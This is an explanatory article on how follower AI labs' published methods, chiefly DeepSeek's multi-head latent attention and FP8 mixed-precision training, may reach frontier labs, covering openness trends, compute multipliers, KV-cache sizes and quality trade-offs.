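# How published research from follower AI labs reaches the frontier leaders

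## Who publishes, who leads, and what is at stake

Large language models are programs that produce text and computer code by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. A few companies build the most capable ones. Until the early 2020s those companies described their methods in research papers, often in enough detail for others to repeat the work. They now publish much less, and the fullest public accounts of how to build a large model come from companies whose models trail the best by some months. Prominent examples are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and earlier Meta, with its Llama models. Anyone can read their papers, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. How much those researchers learn from them bears on whether the strongest labs share most of their know-how and so stay close together, or whether one of them could pull far ahead using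 methods that nobody else has.

### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that training sets. In *The DeepSeek Series*, an overview for software engineers, Mohanty (2025) distinguishes these from hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters.

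Nearly all large language models share one design, the Transformer, which is a stack of many similar layers. Each layer has an attention step, which weights earlier tokens by relevance and draws on them, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token on its own. Attention needs more computation and memory as the text grows, because the model must compare each new token with all the earlier ones. The feed-forward step typically accounts for most of the arithmetic. Much of DeepSeek's published work reduces the computation or memory that one of these steps needs. Its multi-head latent attention, for instance, shrinks the memory needed for attention.

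Training sets the model's parameters. In the long first stage, called pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Shorter stages, together called post-training, then train the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Inference is the use of the finished model. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference every time someone sends a request, so a method can be valuable for reducing either cost.

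The usual measure of the work in training is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total count of these operations. (Chip makers quote a similar-looking figure, operations per second, which is a speed.) Mohanty gives the relation that DeepSeek used in its first report:

$$C = M \times D$$

where *C* is the training compute, *M* the operations per token and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. A common rule of thumb sets *M* at about six operations for each parameter that a token uses, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reported that its largest model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, that each token uses only 49 billion of them, and that pre-training took 33 trillion tokens. Six times 49 billion times 33 trillion comes to roughly 10<sup>25</sup>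 FLOP. The estimate leaves out post-training and all the experiments that came before, but an outsider can at least make it, because DeepSeek published the figures.

### Leaders and followers

A leader is a lab whose best model is at or near the top of broad capability measures at the time in question. In 2025 and 2026 the leaders have mainly been OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and "the frontier" usually means the level their best models have reached. A follower is a lab whose best model trails the leaders' by months. DeepSeek's V4 report places its own model about three to six months behind the frontier, judging by reasoning tests. These labels refer to finished models, so a follower can still be the first to find a particular method. Leaders would have nothing to learn from followers if this didn't happen.

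Meta is a borderline case between leader and follower. It has a leader's money, and it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues note in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that many Chinese developers at first based their models on Meta's Llama. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and several Wall Street analysts saw DeepSeek's progress as a sign that Meta had fallen behind. That month Bloomberg, in a story carried by TechCentral, cited unnamed sources who said Meta had set up a team to analyse how DeepSeek built its models, as it had earlier done for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Bloomberg also reported that Meta planned to invest up to $65 billion in AI in 2025. Llama counts as a follower's effort because its models trailed the best and Meta gave them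 away. But Meta was also likely to use other followers' methods, and it had enough chips to apply them on a leader's scale.

### How the direction of publishing changed

Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 in a paper that described the whole design. In 2020 a team at OpenAI published early work on scaling laws, the regular relation between training computation and model quality. Dario Amodei, who led that team and is now chief executive of Anthropic, recalls the work in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Every lab that has trained a large model since has relied on one or both of these results.

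OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) followed a different policy. It devotes many pages to exam scores and risks but very few lines to how OpenAI built the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer-style model that OpenAI pre-trained on public and licensed data, then adjusted with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people's judgments of the model's answers steer further training. The report contains "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute", data or training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons.

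The section on scaling shows the effect of the policy rather well. OpenAI's researchers wanted to know how good GPT-4 would be before they had finished training it. They trained much smaller models, with thousands of times less compute, and fitted a curve to the results:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here *L* is the model's final prediction error, *C* is the training compute, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted using the small models. The curve predicted GPT-4's error accurately, so rivals learned that such a forecast was possible at GPT-4's size. OpenAI kept secret the infrastructure and optimization methods that made its training runs predictable enough for the forecast to work.

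Other labs kept publishing detailed papers. Mohanty reviews four that DeepSeek issued in about a year. The first, from January 2024, covered how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more data. The second introduced multi-head latent attention and a version of the mixture of experts, a design in which only a few of many parallel sub-networks process each token. The third, the December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, described a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained in under 2.8 million chip-hours, partly by using 8-bit numbers. The fourth explained the reinforcement learning behind R1. Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Meta (which makes Llama) also published reports alongside their models. By the end of 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful models openly. Baidu had joined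 them that June, although its chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models.

The leaders still share some of their work. OpenAI, for example, has released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in December 2025, 22 open releases from five Chinese labs ranked above it on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. They also warn that developers can game such rankings.

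### Reports, weights and code

"Open" can refer to the release of a technical report, a model's weights or its training code, and each gives a rival something different. A technical report is a paper in which a developer describes a model's design, training and tests. A rival can try the method in a model of its own. Open weights are the trained parameters, released for download, usually without the training data. Anybody with enough hardware can run, test and adapt the model. The weights also allow a partial check on the report. Amodei points out that outsiders can verify the size of DeepSeek's model but have to take the number of training tokens on trust. Training code, together with the data, would let someone else repeat the training. Meinhardt and colleagues note that many people reserve the term "open source" for releases that include both the code and the data, and that few releases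 do.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured some of these differences by scoring 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. The table shows the share of indicators that six of the companies met in three areas relevant to building a model.

| Company (model) | Model information | Compute | Properties of the data |
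|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1) | 75% | 44% | 20% |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3) | 75% | 11% | 20% |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 75% | 22% | 20% |
| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| OpenAI (o3) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gap between leaders and followers is wide in the first column, which covers four indicators, including the model's size and a detailed account of its architecture. In the last column, the followers' 20% is one indicator out of five, the size of the training data, so they are nearly as closed about data as the leaders. Code is rarer still, and only IBM, of the 13 companies, released code that would let others train its model. The followers are not more open overall. DeepSeek's disclosures are concentrated on engineering, and it averaged 33% across all the index's major areas, which include risk testing and use after release, while Anthropic averaged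 52%.

Openness has also been falling on this measure, but it is hard to say by how much because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators between the 2024 and 2025 scores and made others stricter. The average score dropped from 58 out of 100 to about 41, and Meta's score fell by 29 points, roughly half.

Some releases fall between these categories. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, a regular survey of open models, Brand and Lambert (2026) describe a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi that came with some of the training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by reinforcement. They call this rare at that scale, and note that Nvidia publishes most of the data behind its Nemotron models. In October 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models for customers. *DeepSeek unveils open-source tool to cut AI operating costs for businesses* (Rai,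 2026) reports that AI companies usually guard such techniques closely, and that nobody had yet tested the efficiency gains independently. The followers' openness also has limits. In December 2026 DeepSeek set safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026).

### The compute multiplier

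The value of a published method can be measured by what Amodei's essay calls a compute multiplier, the factor by which the method cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. With a 2x multiplier, reaching 40% would cost $5 million instead of $10 million, and reaching 60% would cost $50 million instead of $100 million.

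Amodei says every frontier company regularly finds such multipliers. Many are small, around 1.2x, some are around 2x, and occasionally one reaches 10x. He guessed that together they cut the cost of a given performance about fourfold each year, compared with the 1.68-fold his team estimated in 2020. These are his own rough figures, without published data behind them, and he gave them while arguing for restricting chip sales to China. However, he runs a lab that constantly looks for multipliers.

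Companies rarely keep the money these multipliers save. Amodei argues that because a better model is worth so much, they spend the same amount or more and train a stronger one. Multipliers also compound. If two methods save on different things, a lab that has a 1.2x method and a 2x method gets 2.4 times as much out of the same chips. Real methods often overlap, so the true total tends to be lower, but modest improvements can still add up to a large one.

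### A shared pool or private leads

Suppose that most useful methods join a shared pool, available to every capable lab soon after someone discovers them. Methods can enter this pool through publication or through independent discovery, when labs find the same method separately. No lab's methods then put it far ahead for long. Labs still differ in money, chips and data, but know-how advances in many small steps that all of them can take.

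A private lead is the advantage a lab gets from methods its rivals do not have. One such method may give only a small advantage, but the concern is that unpublished methods accumulate and build on each other until the lab produces a model that its rivals cannot match with the chips they have.

A lab's lead depends heavily on how long its methods stay secret. Suppose a lab finds eight 1.2x methods a year, the methods compound fully, and its rivals find nothing of their own. A year's methods multiply to about 4.3x, close to Amodei's guess for a year's progress. If each method stays secret for six months, the lab holds about four that its rivals lack, worth roughly 2.1x. If each stays secret for two years, it holds sixteen, worth about 18x, even though it has done the same research. These assumptions are extreme, since capable rivals do find things, and what counts in practice is the difference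 between one lab's secrets and another's. A single 10x discovery could also open a gap at once, since it is worth about as much as thirteen 1.2x methods.

Amodei raises the possibility that AI systems will eventually help make better AI systems, which could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. He was writing about the United States and China, but the same mechanism would help a lab whose secret methods improved the models its own researchers use.

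The two cases can also coexist when a lab adds private methods to a common base. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, GPT-4 combines a publicly known design and style of fine-tuning with a great deal that OpenAI did not disclose. DeepSeek's V4 shows how much a lab can build from the common base. In its report, DeepSeek credits other researchers' papers for the Transformer, for the Muon optimizer (a procedure for adjusting parameters during training) and for the original form of the connections between the model's layers, which DeepSeek modified for stability.

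A leader could use V4 in the same way without saying so. In 2025 Amodei wrote that, to the extent American labs had not already found DeepSeek's efficiency improvements, both American and Chinese labs would soon apply them in training runs costing billions of dollars. But he also wrote that American companies would match DeepSeek's low costs through their own continuing progress, not by copying. Both statements could be true, for different methods. Outsiders would struggle to tell which applied to a given method, because a leader that borrowed it, found it independently or had been using it all along would end up with much the same model and would be unlikely to publish how it got the method.

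## Multi-head latent attention: a smaller memory for generating text

DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in May 2024 and used it again in V3 and R1. Google researchers had already published two other ways to shrink the memory that attention needs, so how much a leading lab could gain from MLA depends partly on which methods it already had.

### Queries, keys and values

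For every token, a language model holds a list of numbers, the hidden state, which represents the token and what the model has worked out about its context. In DeepSeek-V3 this list has 7,168 entries. The attention step multiplies it by matrices of trained parameters to produce three vectors: a query, a key and a value. A query works like a search term, a key like the label on a folder, and a value like the folder's contents. To update token *t*, the model compares its query with the key of every token up to that point, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it mixes in:

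$$\mathbf{o}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \text{Softmax}_j\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}_t^{T}\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)\mathbf{v}_j$$

Here **q**, **k** and **v** are the query, key and value, and *d<sub>h</sub>* is the number of entries in each. The product of a query and a key is a single score. Dividing by the square root of *d<sub>h</sub>* keeps the scores in a manageable range, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that sum to one.

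A layer runs many of these comparisons in parallel. Each one, called an attention head, has its own matrices, so different heads can pick up different relations between words. A final matrix combines the heads' results. This standard design is called multi-head attention.

### The KV cache

A model generates text one token at a time, and each new token's query needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Since those don't change, the model computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, explains that the model then only has to compute a key and a value for the newest token. Without the cache, it would have to recompute the keys and values for the whole text at every step.

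The price is memory. In the notation of *Grouped Value Attention* (2026), a layer of standard multi-head attention with *H* heads stores

$$N_{\text{multi-head}} = 2\,T H d_h$$

numbers for a text of *T* tokens. The 2 is there because each head keeps a key and a value. The cache grows with every token, and every conversation needs its own.

Zhao and colleagues put the cache of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 516 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 10,000 tokens, perhaps twenty pages of text, takes about 5.2 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so it could hold about 15 such conversations if it held nothing else. In practice the model's parameters also take up memory, and companies spread one large model over many chips, but memory still limits how many conversations those chips can hold. One conversation of 128,000 tokens would take about 66 gigabytes.

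Fetching the cache is a problem as well as storing it. A modern chip can do arithmetic up to a hundred times faster than it can load numbers from memory, so it works efficiently only if it does many operations on each number it loads. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, showed that training meets this condition and generation doesn't. In training, the model processes a whole text at once. In generation, it handles one new token per step and has to load the entire cache again to do so. Shazeer, then at Google, worked out that the ratio of memory loads to arithmetic operations in generation is roughly

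$$\frac{n}{d} + \frac{1}{b}$$

where *n* is the length of the text, *d* the size of the hidden state and *b* the number of texts the chip processes together. A low ratio is good. Serving more users at once shrinks the second term but does nothing for the first, because each user brings another cache to load.

### Sharing keys and values between heads

Shazeer's solution was multi-query attention. Every head keeps its own query, but all the heads share one key and one value per token. This divides the size of the cache by the number of heads, *h*, and reduces the troublesome *n*/*d* term to *n*/(*dh*).

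He tested it on a small English-to-German translation model with eight heads, and enlarged another part of the network so that both versions had 211 million parameters. Generating a token took 3.8 microseconds of chip time instead of 46. Translation quality, on the BLEU scale that compares output with human translations, fell from 26.7 to 26.5. Giving the model fewer or smaller heads instead lowered the score further, to between 25.8 and 26.2. The pattern was the same in a language model.

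The sharing hurt larger models more. In *GQA* (2023), Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, also at Google, trained several models with multi-query attention from scratch. The models' errors jumped repeatedly during pre-training, and training broke down immediately when the researchers tried to adapt them to tasks with long inputs. Google had nevertheless used multi-query attention in PaLM, one of its large language models.

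Ainslie and colleagues proposed a compromise called grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares one key and one value. With *G* groups the cache holds 2*TGd<sub>h</sub>* numbers, so one group gives multi-query attention and as many groups as heads gives the standard design. They tested it with eight groups on T5, an older Google model, and averaged scores for summarisation, translation and question answering. Standard attention scored 47.2 and took 1.51 seconds per example, eight groups scored 47.1 and took 0.28 seconds, and multi-query attention scored 46.6 and took 0.24 seconds. Eight groups therefore kept nearly all of standard attention's quality and most of multi-query attention's speed, although Ainslie and colleagues warned that the summarisation score is a flawed measure and that they hadn't compared their models with ones trained from scratch.

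That last caveat arose because a lab could use the method to upgrade a model it already had. Ainslie and colleagues started from finished models, averaged the keys and values within each group, and continued pre-training for 5% of the original steps. They also credited another developer, Markus Rabe, with independently finding grouped-query attention and putting it in a public code library.

### Storing a compressed vector

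By 2024, most large open models, including Llama and Qwen, used grouped-query attention, which saves memory by having groups of heads share keys and values. DeepSeek instead kept separate keys and values for each head and changed what the model stores.

In MLA the model multiplies each token's hidden state by a compression matrix to get a much shorter latent vector:

$$\mathbf{c}_t^{KV} = W^{DKV}\mathbf{h}_t$$

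Here **h**<sub>*t*</sub> is the hidden state of token *t* and *W<sup>DKV</sup>* is the compression matrix, whose entries the model learns during training along with everything else. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the compression in that model goes from 7,168 numbers to 512. The cache keeps this vector in place of the keys and values. Two more matrices expand it again when the model needs them:

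$$\mathbf{k}_t^{C} = W^{UK}\mathbf{c}_t^{KV}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_t^{C} = W^{UV}\mathbf{c}_t^{KV}$$

The results contain a separate key and value for every head. In V3, a token's keys total 16,384 numbers, for 128 heads of 128 numbers each, and so do its values. The model computes all of them from one hidden state of 7,168 numbers, so the full set of 32,768 can't contain more information than that. Training then finds a way to compress this information into the short vector while keeping the part the heads use.

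Expanding the vectors of all earlier tokens at every step would waste much of the benefit, since the chip would have to handle full-size keys and values again. A little algebra avoids this. For one head *i*, with its own slice of the expansion matrix, the score that compares the new token *t* with an earlier token *j* is

$$\mathbf{q}_{t,i}^{T}\left(W_i^{UK}\mathbf{c}_j^{KV}\right) = \left(\left(W_i^{UK}\right)^{T}\mathbf{q}_{t,i}\right)^{T}\mathbf{c}_j^{KV}$$

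On the left, the model expands the stored vector of every earlier token. On the right, it converts the query once and compares the result directly with the stored vectors, which gives the same answer. With 10,000 earlier tokens, one conversion per head replaces 10,000 expansions. The matrix that makes the query and the matrix that converts it are both fixed after training, so engineers can multiply them together in advance and skip the separate conversion too. They call this absorbing the matrix.

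*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) shows that the same trick works for the values. The model takes the weighted sum of the latent vectors and applies the value matrix once to the total. Engineers can merge that matrix into the one that combines the heads' outputs. McCormick (2025), in *The Inner Workings of Multihead Latent Attention (MLA)*, describes the gain as fewer memory reads.

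*TransMLA* (Meng, Yao and Zhang, 2025) points out that, after absorption, MLA looks like multi-query attention with one wide shared vector for each token. But each MLA head still applies its own matrices to that vector, through its query and its output, while every head in multi-query attention has to use the same finished key.

### A separate part for position

Attention also needs each token's position, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words. Most recent models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. When the model multiplies a rotated query by a rotated key, the score reflects the distance between the two tokens.

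If the model rotated the rebuilt key, a different rotation for each position would sit between the query matrix and the expansion matrix, so no single matrix could absorb both. Rotating the cached latent vector instead doesn't allow an exact merge either, as *Compressed Convolutional Attention* (2025) notes.

DeepSeek gave position its own small key, which the model computes straight from the hidden state:

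$$\mathbf{k}_t^{R} = \text{RoPE}\left(W^{KR}\mathbf{h}_t\right), \qquad \mathbf{k}_{t,i} = \left[\mathbf{k}_{t,i}^{C};\ \mathbf{k}_t^{R}\right]$$

The brackets mean that the model joins the two vectors end to end. The position key has 64 entries in V3, and all the heads share it. Each head's query also has two parts, one for content and one for position, so the score for head *i* is the sum of two products:

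$$\frac{\left(\mathbf{q}_{t,i}^{C}\right)^{T}\mathbf{k}_{j,i}^{C} + \left(\mathbf{q}_{t,i}^{R}\right)^{T}\mathbf{k}_{j}^{R}}{\sqrt{d_h + d_h^{R}}}$$

where *d<sub>h</sub><sup>R</sup>* is the length of the position part. The model absorbs the expansion matrix in the content product and handles the position product the ordinary way. The cache therefore holds two things for each token and layer, the latent vector and the position key.

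This split also helped DeepSeek lengthen V3's context. DeepSeek trained the model mostly on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, then extended its context to 32,000 and later 128,000 in two short phases of 1,000 steps each. The extension technique changes how RoPE treats distant positions, and DeepSeek applied it only to the shared position key. V3 also compresses its queries to 1,536 numbers, but this only saves memory during training, since the cache doesn't hold queries.

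### How much smaller the cache is

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the sizes needed to compare MLA with the alternatives. The table shows how many numbers one layer would store for one token if V3 kept its 128 heads of 128 entries and changed only its form of attention.

| Form of attention | Calculation | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 2 × 128 × 128 | 32,768 |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 2 × 8 × 128 | 2,048 |
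| MLA | 512 + 64 | 576 |
| Multi-query | 2 × 128 | 256 |

MLA stores about 57 times less than multi-head attention. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) makes the same comparison in bytes, with 1,152 per token in each layer for MLA and 65,536 for multi-head attention, at two bytes per number. Over V3's 61 layers, MLA needs 70 kilobytes per token, and multi-head attention would need 4 megabytes. A chip with 40 gigabytes free for caches could hold one conversation of 10,000 tokens with multi-head attention and about 56 with MLA.

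These figures slightly overstate MLA's saving, because a developer who wanted multi-head attention wouldn't have chosen so many heads of that size. The heads' combined width usually equals that of the hidden state, which has 7,168 entries in V3. Multi-head attention would then store 14,336 numbers, and MLA would save 96%. But few large models still used multi-head attention by then. Compared with grouped-query attention with eight groups, MLA saves 72%. Zhao and colleagues compared V3 with two complete models that use grouped-query attention, and found that Qwen-2.5 72B stores 4.7 times as much per token as V3 and Llama 3.1 405B stores 7.3 times as much.

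Articles about MLA often quote a saving of 93.3%, which comes from DeepSeek-V2. According to an unsigned explainer, *Why MLA replaced MHA*, DeepSeek was comparing V2 with its own earlier 67-billion-parameter model. Those models differ in more than their attention, whereas the 98% figure compares two designs inside a single model. The 93.3% saving depends on how many layers and heads the older model had, whether its heads already shared keys, and how many bits each stored number took up.

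How much a leading lab would gain from switching to multi-head latent attention depends on the design it uses now, which outsiders rarely know. A lab using grouped-query attention would shrink its cache by a factor of three or four, while a lab with its own unpublished design might gain nothing.

### What happens to quality

A smaller cache is useful only if the model stays as good, which is why developers mostly avoid multi-query attention even though it stores less than MLA. For its V2 report, DeepSeek compared MLA with the alternatives using ablations, experiments that change one part of a design and keep the rest fixed. According to Raschka, who writes explanations of language-model designs, grouped-query attention performed worse than multi-head attention, while MLA matched multi-head attention or slightly exceeded it in some comparisons. In the V3 report, DeepSeek claims only that MLA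 performs comparably to multi-head attention.

Meng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek had published no experiment comparing MLA with grouped-query attention. Raschka describes the results of such an experiment, so Meng and colleagues probably overlooked it. They proved that any grouped-query layer can be rewritten as an MLA layer with an equally large cache, but that some MLA layers have no grouped-query equivalent. MLA can therefore represent more at the same cache size. The proof leaves out position encoding, and a design that can represent more doesn't necessarily learn more.

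*GLM-5* (2026), which describes a model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI developed with Tsinghua University, reports an independent comparison of MLA with grouped-query attention in eight groups. MLA did worse at first, and Zhipu's researchers traced the problem to the Muon optimizer. Muon evens out the size of its changes to a matrix, and they had been applying it to each expansion matrix as a whole. When they split each matrix into one piece per head, so that different heads could change at different rates, most of the gap closed.

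| Design | Reading (RACE) | Reasoning (BBH) | Maths (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 79.6 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 38.5 |
| MLA | 77.8 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 33.5 |
| MLA, Muon applied per head | 79.9 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 36.7 |
| The same, with fewer and wider heads | 79.6 | 51.3 | 47.5 | 36.6 |

With the fix, MLA still scores 1.5 to 2.6 points below grouped-query attention on three of the four tests, so Zhipu is being generous when it describes the two as matching. But MLA's cache holds 576 numbers, compared with 2,048 for grouped-query attention, and Zhipu judged this a good enough trade to use MLA in its model. Raschka lists Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 3 among the other models that use it.

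DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW, an older optimizer than Muon, and its results held for that recipe. A lab that copied the formulas exactly but trained with Muon would have got a worse model and might well have concluded that MLA doesn't work. A leader's training recipe probably differs from DeepSeek's in many ways that outsiders can't see, so the leader would have to repeat the comparison before trusting the result.

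### What MLA costs

MLA uses less memory but more arithmetic. After absorption, each head compares vectors of 576 numbers for every earlier token, where a grouped-query head compares 128. This works well on a chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory, but less well on one with little spare computing power. Zhipu's researchers say that DeepSeek chose V3's number of heads to suit the H800, the Nvidia chip it trained on, and that the choice is wrong for other hardware. They cut the number of heads by a third and widened each one from 192 numbers to 256. This reduced the computation needed for generation without changing the amount needed for training, and scores stayed about the same, as the last row of the table shows.

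Performance can depend heavily on the hardware. *GQLA* (2026) converted a 671-billion-parameter model to run in either a form close to MLA or a grouped form. On eight Nvidia H20 chips, the grouped form produced 22% to 35% more output than the MLA-like form at the same batch sizes. The paper tested the full model only on this set-up, so the gain may not carry over to other chips.

Raschka notes that MLA also requires more complex software to serve a model to users than grouped-query attention does, and thinks the extra complexity is worthwhile mainly for very large models whose caches dominate their memory use. Programmers have to write one routine for generation, which uses the absorbed matrices, and another for training and reading prompts, which uses full keys and values.

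MLA also doesn't stop the cache from growing with the length of the text. It makes each token's entry smaller, but a text of a million tokens still has a million entries in every layer, which take up about 70 gigabytes in total in a model of V3's dimensions. DeepSeek's newer models also merge the entries of neighbouring tokens, and their sparse attention reads only some of the entries. DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that at a million tokens V4-Pro needs 10% of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a second version of this compressed attention.

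A developer also has to choose MLA before training starts, because the compression and expansion matrices are trained with the rest of the model. Grouped-query attention is easier to add later, as Ainslie and colleagues showed with their 5% of extra training. Meng and colleagues tried to make MLA easy to add later too, by factoring the key and value matrices of finished grouped-query models into a compression and an expansion. Two converted Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, did better than the originals on maths and code after further training. The researchers couldn't fully explain why, since adding the extra parameters without the factoring raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems by only 0.15 points. The converted models' caches were as large as before, so the conversion didn't save the memory that DeepSeek had designed MLA to save.

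A leader that read the V2 report in May 2024 would in practice have had to wait until it next trained a model from scratch to get that saving in full. Its customers couldn't have seen the change directly. They might have noticed lower prices or longer contexts, but those have many other possible causes.

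## Training in 8-bit numbers and with many experts

Multi-head latent attention saves memory mainly when a finished model generates text. DeepSeek used two other methods to reduce the computation needed to train V3. It did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), which makes each operation faster, and it used a mixture of experts, which reduces the number of operations for each token. Other researchers had already published versions of both. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* of December 2024 explained in detail how to use them together in a very large model.

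### How eight bits store a number

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction, much like a number in scientific notation. The sign takes one bit. The exponent sets the number's rough size as a power of two, and the fraction sets its exact value within that size. More exponent bits widen the range of numbers a format can hold, and more fraction bits place its values closer together. Developers have mostly trained language models in BF16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits.

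Engineers from Nvidia, Arm and Intel proposed two 8-bit formats in 2022. As Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, describe them, E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, while E5M2 has five and two. (The M stands for mantissa, another word for the fraction.) An ordinary E4M3 number has the value

$$x = (-1)^{S} \times 2^{E-7} \times \left(1 + \frac{M}{8}\right)$$

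where *S* is the sign bit, *E* the stored exponent and *M* the stored fraction, from 0 to 7. The bits 0 1001 011, for instance, mean a positive number with *E* = 9 and *M* = 3, which is 4 × 1.375, or 5.5. The next number down is 5, so a chip that needs to store 5.3 in E4M3 has to round it to 5.5.

| Format | Largest value | Smallest value above zero | Values from 4 up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4M3 | 448 | about 0.002 | 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5 |
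| E5M2 | 57,344 | about 0.000015 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

BF16 has 128 values in the interval covered by the last column. Micikevicius and colleagues recommended E4M3 for a model's parameters and for its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. They recommended E5M2 for gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter, because gradients vary more widely in size.

### Rounding errors and outliers

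Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, in which a chip multiplies thousands of pairs of numbers and adds up the products. Random rounding errors partly cancel in the sum, but errors that are mostly in one direction build up from layer to layer and step to step. In bad cases, the model's prediction error (its loss) climbs until the model stops learning, which engineers call divergence.

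Rounding can also erase parameter updates. V3's learning rate, which roughly limits how much a parameter typically changes in one step, peaked at 0.00022. Near 0.1, neighbouring E4M3 values are about 0.008 apart, so a parameter stored only in FP8 would round back to its old value after almost every step. Developers therefore use mixed-precision training, in which they update a 32-bit master copy of the parameters and make an FP8 copy of it for the multiplications.

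Outliers, a few numbers far larger than the rest, are harder to handle. Before converting numbers to FP8, the software multiplies them by a scale that brings the largest one close to 448, and it undoes the scaling afterwards. Micikevicius and colleagues used one scale for each tensor (a whole array of numbers). If the tensor contains an outlier, the scale that fits it pushes everything else towards zero.

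Suppose a row of activations contains one value of 896 and many values around 0.01. (These numbers are invented, and the outlier is extreme.) A single scale for the whole row has to halve every value so that 896 fits within E4M3's maximum of 448. The small values then fall at the bottom of E4M3's range, where it can hold only multiples of 1/512. After the software undoes the scaling, each small value has become a multiple of about 0.0039. Now suppose each tile of 128 neighbouring values has its own scale. In a tile without the outlier, where the largest value is 0.0140, the scale is 448 / 0.0140, or 32,000. The table shows what happens to four values in that tile.

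| Original value | One scale for the whole row | One scale for the tile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0140 | 0.0156 | 0.0140 |
| −0.0052 | −0.0039 | −0.0050 |
| 0.0061 | 0.0078 | 0.0060 |
| 0.0017 | 0 | 0.00175 |

The errors are 12%, 25%, 28% and 100% with a single scale, but at most 4% with a separate scale for the tile. The outlier still reduces the precision of the other 127 values in its tile, but a row of activations in V3 has 7,168 numbers, or 56 tiles, and the outlier doesn't affect the other 55.

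### DeepSeek-V3's recipe

DeepSeek used FP8 for all three matrix multiplications in a linear layer, the part of a network that multiplies activations by parameters. One multiplication makes the prediction and the other two calculate the gradients. In theory, FP8 doubles the speed compared with BF16. DeepSeek gave each 1×128 tile of activations, which holds 128 numbers from one token, its own scale. Parameters are less prone to outliers, so each 128×128 block of them shares a scale. DeepSeek calculated every scale from the current numbers, whereas some earlier frameworks estimated it from the largest values in previous steps. Tiles this small don't need much range, so DeepSeek could use E4M3 throughout, even for gradients, and keep the extra fraction bit.

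DeepSeek also tried 128×128 blocks for the activations' gradients. These would have simplified the software, because training reads these numbers by row in one direction and by column in the other, and a square block suits both. But a test model with 16 billion parameters diverged in a run of about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek attributes this to gradients differing sharply in size from token to token, so that a block spanning 128 tokens mixes outliers with small numbers. A lab that reads this can avoid a sensible-looking shortcut that fails only after a long run.

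Another problem was that DeepSeek's Nvidia H800 chips keep only about 14 bits when adding up FP8 products, so small products are partly lost once the running total is large. In DeepSeek's test with random matrices, sums of 4,096 products were wrong by up to nearly 2%. Its engineers had the chip copy the partial sum into a 32-bit register after every 128 products and add it to the total there. Since 128 is also the length of a tile, the chip could undo the tile's scaling at the same time with little extra work.

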